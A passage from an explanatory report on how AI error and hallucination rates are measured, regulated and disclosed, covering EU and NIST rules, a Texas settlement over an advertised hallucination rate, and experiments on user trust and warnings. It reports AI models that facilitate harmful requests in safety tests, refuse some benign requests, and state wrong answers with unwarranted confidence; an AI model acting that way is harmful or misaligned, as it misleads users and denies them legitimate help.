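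None of these accuracy duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for regulated products. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Articles 13 and 15 set no maximum error rate and don't prescribe a denominator or a confidence interval. The invented model in the first section, which got 10 of 100 questions wrong and abstained on 30, could therefore have a declared error rate of 10%, 14% or 25%, depending on the denominator. Article 13 does refer to the accuracy users can expect, which favours estimates for real use over the best available benchmark score. Technical standards may eventually specify more of these details.

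Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to reduce risks until the residual risk is acceptable, so the Act does not demand zero errors.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. These developers must keep technical documentation, which for the most capable models must include evaluation results, metrics and the methods for finding limitations. Regulators can access that documentation, but the law doesn't require developers to publish all of it.

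The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their binding duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Under the safety chapter, signatories commit to rigorous evaluations and to sending the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The chapter focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. A developer could follow it without publishing everyday error rates, such as how often its chatbot invents a citation.

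Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act as well as the EU code. The California act has a similar gap because it is about catastrophic risks. For everyday errors, consumer protection law can matter more, as the Texas case shows.

### Voluntary guidance on benchmarks

The US standards agency NIST has written voluntary guidance that addresses ordinary benchmark errors more directly. The guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST released it as a draft and invited comments until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University researchers submitted their findings on agent reliability in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), because an agent that succeeds once may fail when it repeats the task.

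NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, excludes most questions specific to agents and refers readers to other work, including the study by Rabanser and colleagues. It also leaves out how to interpret results and how to test safeguards adversarially, so a developer could follow it closely and still have no agreed way to report a failure rate under attack.

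NIST AI 800-3, a companion document on statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the success rate on a particular set of questions, while generalized accuracy is the expected success rate on the wider population of questions that the set represents. ExecutiveGov reports that the two can differ and need different calculations.

The difference is clearest for a model that always gives the same answers. Suppose it correctly answers 180 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. Its benchmark accuracy is 90.9% with no uncertainty, because running the test again would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, because another 198 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. A buyer whose questions aren't on the benchmark needs the generalized accuracy.

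To estimate generalized accuracy, NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models. In the simplest version, if p is the probability of a right answer,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the question

The analyst assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, then estimates the curve's width and each model's ability from the results. A model whose ability exceeds the average difficulty by 3 would fail about 5% of the time on a question of average difficulty. But if the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, it would fail about 13% of all questions, because the hard questions add more failures than the easy ones remove.

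NIST tested the approach on 22 leading models and three benchmarks and found that it estimated uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression. Its estimates of question difficulty can also help testers find odd questions, such as one that looks simple but that every model gets wrong.

The gain in precision depends on choosing a suitable statistical model. A bell curve fits GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on *Humanity's First Exam* poorly, because nearly all of them came from 11 prompts. Developers who use a statistical model to estimate very low failure rates should check that its predictions match the clustering in their data.

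### The Texas settlement over a hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical summaries inside hospitals' electronic health records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries for its customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

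The company's website advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit, according to Troutman Pepper (2024). Unless the company defined "critical" and "severe", a hospital couldn't tell whether the two rates covered different errors or which errors they left out.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the state said the advertised rate was "likely inaccurate" and the claims may have violated its law against deceptive trade practices. That law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas attorney general settles with healthcare AI firm over false claims* (2024), but the September 2024 settlement imposed no fine.

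Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, that the rate was the only subject of the agreement, and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court decided who was right, and the settlement didn't establish the true rate.

The agreement deals mainly with how Pieces describes its products. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that if Pieces advertises a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result. Alternatively, it can have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. Pieces also agreed not to mislead customers about accuracy and to warn them about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. The agreement lasts five years, but the company says the state can cancel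 it after one year on request.

Even a rate of 1 per 100,000 would mean 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries. Supporting the company's claim would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe error, and the company had produced more than enough summaries to do this. If each check took a clinician five minutes, the work would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person working full time. An automated grader would be cheaper, but people would have to measure how often it was wrong.

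A company could also count only the errors that doctors report. That is legitimate if the company labels the measure as reported errors per 100,000 summaries, but calling it a hallucination rate would imply that doctors notice and report every hallucination. The settlement's requirement to disclose the definition and method addresses this confusion.

### How many errors to tolerate

A hospital that receives full and honest disclosure still has to decide whether the error rate is low enough. People who argue for zero tolerance, a stated tolerable rate, or matching human performance are often thinking of different kinds of failure.

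Zero tolerance makes most sense for failures that nobody could justify, such as helping someone abuse a child, but it is hard to apply literally as a condition for release. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5 passed all of the single-request child safety tests, while Fable 5.1 passed 99.90%. The difference is within the margin of error, and Anthropic judged the two models' performance comparable. A rule that blocked any model with one recorded failure would have stopped Fable 5.1's release. It would also give developers a reason to run smaller tests, which find fewer failures.

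Zero tolerance works better as a rule for responding to failures. A developer can commit to investigating every confirmed case, and to withdrawing a feature if it can't prevent a recurrence, without claiming that the failure rate is zero. It can also apply zero tolerance to each piece of work, as Artificial Analysis does in its version of Harvey's legal benchmark, where a document with one material hallucination gets no credit.

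Setting a tolerable failure rate makes the accepted risk explicit, as in aviation. European and American guidance for certifying large airplanes limits a catastrophic failure to about one per billion flight hours, a hazardous failure to one per 10 million, and a major failure to one per 100,000.

Regulators derived the strictest figure from past accidents. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of the airplane's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or about one per billion hours.

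A hospital could reason in the same way. Suppose one in 10,000 summaries written by its doctors contains a severe error, and the hospital decides that software may add at most a tenth as many. The software could then make at most one severe error per 100,000 summaries, the same rate that Pieces advertised. If the hospital divided that limit equally among ten kinds of severe error, each kind could occur at most once in a million summaries.

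Developers can't show that a language model meets the limit the way aviation engineers do for an airplane. Engineers combine parts with known failure rates, because checking for catastrophes directly would take three billion hours of flight. If two independent pumps each fail once per 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once per 10 billion hours. Language models' failures aren't independent in this way, since models from different companies tend to fail on the same prompts.

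Aviation regulators also don't assign a failure probability to software in this calculation, because the same conditions trigger a programming error every time, whereas parts wear out. The more dangerous a software failure would be, the stricter the development process regulators require. A language model's persistent errors on particular prompts are more like programming errors than worn parts. A developer can use aviation's method to set a limit, but needs other evidence that its model meets it.

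Human performance is another way to set a limit, since people also make mistakes and would otherwise do much of the work. The comparison is fair only if people and models do the same tasks under the same grading rules. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models scored higher than people, but counting objects in pictures was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. A model with a lower average error rate than people could therefore do worse than them at a job that is mostly counting.

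The average also doesn't show how widely one fault can spread. A doctor who misremembers a drug dose endangers their own patients, while a model that makes the same error could repeat it in every hospital that uses it. Matching the human average is therefore too weak a standard for severe errors that many users could encounter at once.

A developer that releases a model accepts some failure rate, whether or not it states one. The strongest objection to stating a rate is that developers may treat it as permission to stop improving. That is a reason to lower the limit as prevention gets easier, not to leave it unstated. For ordinary mistakes, the rate at which people make them is a sensible starting point. Severe failures need separate, much lower limits, and developers should investigate every confirmed case.

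### A minimum disclosure

The Texas settlement and the AI Act each cover part of a minimum disclosure. The settlement requires a definition and a method, and the AI Act requires the expected accuracy and the circumstances that could change it. The NIST documents add the population of questions and the uncertainty.

Developers could also disclose the exact configuration they tested, following the example of leaderboards. Artificial Analysis lists its leading entry as "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)". "Max" is the reasoning setting, and accuracy falls from 79% to 77% two settings lower. "Fallback" presumably means that another model takes over when a safety filter blocks this one, as happens with Fable 5.1. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its filters and fallback models switched on, switching models made behaviour slightly worse on several measures.

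The table applies the minimum disclosure to Anthropic's result for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai.

| Item | Claude Fable 5.1, harmful requests |
|---|---|
| System and settings | Final model with reasoning on and a near-final claude.ai system prompt; production filters and monitoring off |
| Inputs | Single requests that violate the usage policy, in 16 policy areas and seven languages |
| Definition of failure | The reply facilitates the requested harm |
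| Failure rate | 0.47% of requests |
| Margin of error | ± 0.08 percentage points; confidence level not given with the result |
| Number of prompts and runs | Not given with the result |
| Refusals or abstentions | 0.34% of benign requests refused |
| Grader and its error rates | Deliberately strict grading; error rates not given with the result |
| Earlier models on the same test | 0.46% for Fable 5, 1.46% for Opus 5 |
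| Failures by severity | Not given with the result |

Anthropic discloses most of these items, including refusals and the comparison with earlier models, which many headline safety claims omit. Adding the number of prompts, the number of runs and the confidence level would take one line. Measuring the grader's mistakes and sorting failures by severity would take more work, but a rate near 0.5% depends heavily on both. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.2% of acceptable replies, more than 40% of the reported failures would be false alarms.

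The number of prompts in each policy area and the grader's error rates are missing here, but a company can publish both without revealing any prompts. Developers have a good reason to keep the prompts private, since publishing them could help attackers and let the questions leak into training data.

A short public version could read: "In tests without our production filters, the model helped with about 1 in 210 single requests that broke our policy, and refused about 1 in 290 acceptable requests on similar subjects. These rates don't apply to ordinary conversations or to people who keep trying to get around a refusal." Without the second sentence, a reader could take 1 in 210 as the chance of a harmful reply in everyday use.

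## What users expect and how warnings change it

Publishing a failure rate helps users only if it changes which answers they trust. A warning that stops people from accepting false answers can also make them reject correct ones. In experiments, general warnings have had weak and mixed effects. Information about a particular answer or a particular weakness of the model looks more promising.

### What people think models know

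A model often has usable information about whether its answer is right, but little of it reaches the user. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this gap by showing 301 participants questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asking them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

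The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning ratings at random would score 50%.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People's confidence in the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of that overconfidence. The researchers spread the questions across levels of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of them right, and a participant who expected the models' usual accuracy would have been too confident. The figures in the table depend only on the order of the ratings, so this doesn't explain them.

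In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how certain the explanations sounded ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") and how long they were. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded more certain or was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then simulated a model that expresses its uncertainty accurately by selecting the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these ratings, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if the user can't find a better one. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they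 chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that models seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Human ratings used in training may contribute to this, because raters tended to mark down text that expressed uncertainty. Calibration rewards such as RLCR's can reduce this overconfidence.

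A model's score can also be a poor guide to how well people do with its help. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using its ordinary resources. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so the percentages are dated.

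### How people respond to errors they can see

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026) tested how much visible errors reduce people's use of a tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed, and then a summary of the results. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The middle column below shows the average value of that chance if the tool kept failing at the same rate.

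| Failures seen | Value of the chance | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 30% | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 50% | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Bids fell as failures rose, but by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20 cents. People who had seen the fewest failures undervalued the tool most. Some of their caution may have been reasonable, because they had to write the tool's instructions and might have doubted their skill. Failures on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on complex ones.

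Many wrong answers are harder to spot than a faulty diagram. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five hard two-choice questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-correct chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-correct chatbot no more often than the always-wrong one (38% and 48% of the time, respectively).

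Participants were unlikely to notice the errors themselves because the researchers chose difficult questions. Students in a preliminary test got 47% right, about the same as guessing. Trust in the chatbot started high instead of growing gradually as the chatbot proved reliable, and it fell when people saw evidence of errors. In a separate comparison, participants followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

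Feedback like this is rare outside the laboratory. A lawyer who files a brief with a citation that a model invented may not find out until an opponent checks it. People may therefore not learn how reliable a model is from repeated use alone.

### General warnings

ChatGPT's standing notice is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses in each of three ambiguous cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that favoured the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

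The trial is weaker evidence against warnings than its title implies. Few students took the advice, so a warning could not have reduced that number by much. The 95% confidence interval is also consistent with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. And since the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the trial can't show whether the warning helped students reject bad advice.

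Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured separately how often people accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult reasoning questions from a law school admission test, showed them advice from GPT-4o and let them answer again. By design, about half of the advice was wrong. The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

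| Change to the advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 34% |
| General reminder to verify it | 44% | 29% |
| Highlighting of words the model was unsure of | 38% | 48% |
| Reasoning that implied the answer without stating it | 37% | 42% |

The general reminder was the only change that reduced both mistakes. Its success on the reasoning questions may be due to chance, because the researchers made dozens of comparisons and the reminder did not clearly help when the same people estimated how many beans were in a jar. Bo and colleagues caution that a fixed reminder may stop working once people have seen it many times.

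With highlighting, the share of wrong advice that people followed fell by 18 percentage points, but the share of right advice they rejected was 14 points higher, an increase that could be due to chance. If both effects are real and stay the same size, whether highlighting helps overall depends on how accurate the model is. The table applies both effects to 100 pieces of advice that conflict with a user's first answer.

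| Right advice | Wrong advice no longer followed | Additional right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 9 | 7 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.9 | 13.3 |

With the more accurate model, highlighting would do more harm than good unless following wrong advice were about 15 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. A warning that makes people more cautious about every answer becomes harder to justify as residual error rates fall.

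### Information about a particular answer

Ideally, a warning would make people doubt wrong answers without making them doubt right ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people single chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with confidence or source indicators added. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the answers seemed, which disappeared once people learned whether the answers were correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether the indicators would change how people act.

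Interviews with eight users suggest that one reason confidence figures may not work well is that people interpret them differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to. A label such as "85% confident" could therefore lead users to check less because they misunderstand it.

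Citations let people check an answer. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) as the clearest evidence that explanations and sources work differently. Explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. The size of these effects depends on the questions. Participants who saw neither explanations nor sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

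Another approach is to describe where a model tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three domains. They consider this more promising than a general warning, though the evidence is limited.

A system could also adapt to how much its user trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a model that gave supporting explanations to people with low trust in it and counterarguments to people with high trust. Under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4% among people with low trust, and over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4% among people with high trust. However, the method requires information about how much each person trusts the system.

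Some systems give a person the questions a model is least sure about. This works less well if the person sees the model's answer first. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of assistance on such questions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. When people saw the model's outputs directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

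### Whether people check less when errors are rarer

If people check less as a model improves, they lose some of the benefit of its lower error rate. Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of documents and a reviewer catches 80% of them, so 0.4% of documents go out with an error. If the model's error rate halves to 1% but the reviewer now catches only 50%, 0.5% of documents go out with an error. When the error rate halves, more errors get through only if the reviewer's miss rate more than doubles, which can't happen if the reviewer was already missing half or more.

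Research on inspection and automation makes it plausible that users check less. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It also cites Bastani and Cachon's analysis, in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes older studies of aviation and monitoring in which people overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag.

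Checking less can also be reasonable. If each check takes five minutes and catches any error present, finding one error takes an average of 100 minutes when one answer in 20 is wrong, and 83 hours when one in 1,000 is wrong. Whether 83 hours is worth spending depends on how much harm the error would do.

The experiments on AI advice don't settle the question. The lowest failure rate that Anthis and colleagues showed anyone was 10%, and they measured willingness to use a tool, not how carefully people checked its work. Other experiments show that checking can fail for different reasons:

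- In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. People with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.
- NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received error-free advice.
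- In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewing an agent's work missed small but important errors. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

An organization can measure how well its own reviewers catch errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes planting known errors in work that someone has already verified, and recording false alarms as well as misses. If real errors occur once in 1,000 documents, collecting 50 of them would take about 50,000 documents, while a tester can plant 50 in a much smaller batch. But if rarity makes people miss errors, a batch with many planted errors will make reviewers look more vigilant than they are in normal work.

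### Disappearing medical disclaimers

Warnings in models' answers have become less common, at least in medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put each of 500 medical questions three times to models released from 2022 to 2025. They counted as disclaimers only statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

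| Year of model release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Disclaimer rates varied widely between developers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers in 2024, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none in 2025. For interpretations of medical images, the average disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

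Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though such advice may be more useful to a patient than a reminder that the model is an AI. They also used the models through programming interfaces, so their figures exclude any notice shown on a chat website. For images, models with better diagnostic accuracy included fewer disclaimers. Newer training could explain both the higher accuracy and the fewer disclaimers, so the correlation doesn't show that developers removed disclaimers because the models had improved.

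The researchers want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer matters more than simply including one, because general warnings seem to have little effect. Across all the models, only 2.5% of answers to questions about drug safety and interactions had disclaimers, although a specific caution in those answers could prevent serious harm.

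### How courts have treated warnings

A warning can affect a company's liability even if it doesn't change what users do. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court considered ChatGPT's warnings in deciding whether a reasonable reader would have treated the output as fact. The journalist had not believed the claim, and the court also found insufficient evidence that OpenAI was at fault, so the case does not establish that a warning alone is enough to avoid liability.

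In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues note that the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, and that correct information elsewhere on its website did not protect the airline. A company may therefore be unable to make customers responsible for checking its chatbot's answers by publishing the right answer on another page.

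In June 2026, a Munich court went further and held that the AI summaries in Google's search results are the company's own words, which makes Google liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Google will reportedly appeal (Tech Times, 2026, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*), so the decision may not stand.

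These cases involve different laws. Walters and the Munich publishers complained about false statements that a system made to others, while Moffatt had relied on the answer as a customer. A warning on the screen reaches the person using the system, but it can't alert someone whose reputation is harmed by a conversation they never see.

Professionals who use AI have duties of their own. Courts in several countries have penalized lawyers for filing invented citations, and Blanchard and colleagues note that judges treated these as failures to verify rather than excusable faults in a tool. Customers have a reason to ignore the warning below a chatbot's answer if the company advertises the chatbot as reliable or its answers as already checked.

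The Georgia court asked what a reasonable reader would understand, while the experiments measure what actual readers do. A warning could therefore help a company in court without changing anyone's behaviour, so a favourable ruling is no evidence that the warning protects users.

### What to tell users

The experiments support telling users about specific weaknesses and how to check for them. For example, a notice could say, "This assistant often miscounts objects in pictures. If the number matters, count them yourself." Factual claims are easier to check when the answer links to the supporting passage instead of a long document.

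A developer that shows confidence labels should tell users how often answers with each label are correct, such as "about 85 of every 100", after confirming that the figure holds for the questions its users ask. The experiment by Jones and colleagues also suggests that developers should tell users when an answer they received turns out to be wrong. A standing notice is easy to keep, but developers shouldn't count it as a safeguard without evidence that it changes what people do.

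Little guidance exists on how to communicate very low error rates. Jones and colleagues mention older experiments in which people relied more on algorithms described as more accurate, but found no study of persuasion by language models that had systematically varied the model's stated or observed accuracy. People might treat "wrong once in 200 answers" and "wrong once in 2,000" the same way, or stop checking answers after seeing either figure. Most of the experiments also lasted only a few questions, so they can't show what happens after months of nearly faultless answers. A developer could investigate both problems by showing its measured error rate to a random half of its users, then recording for several months how often each half opens a source or corrects an answer.
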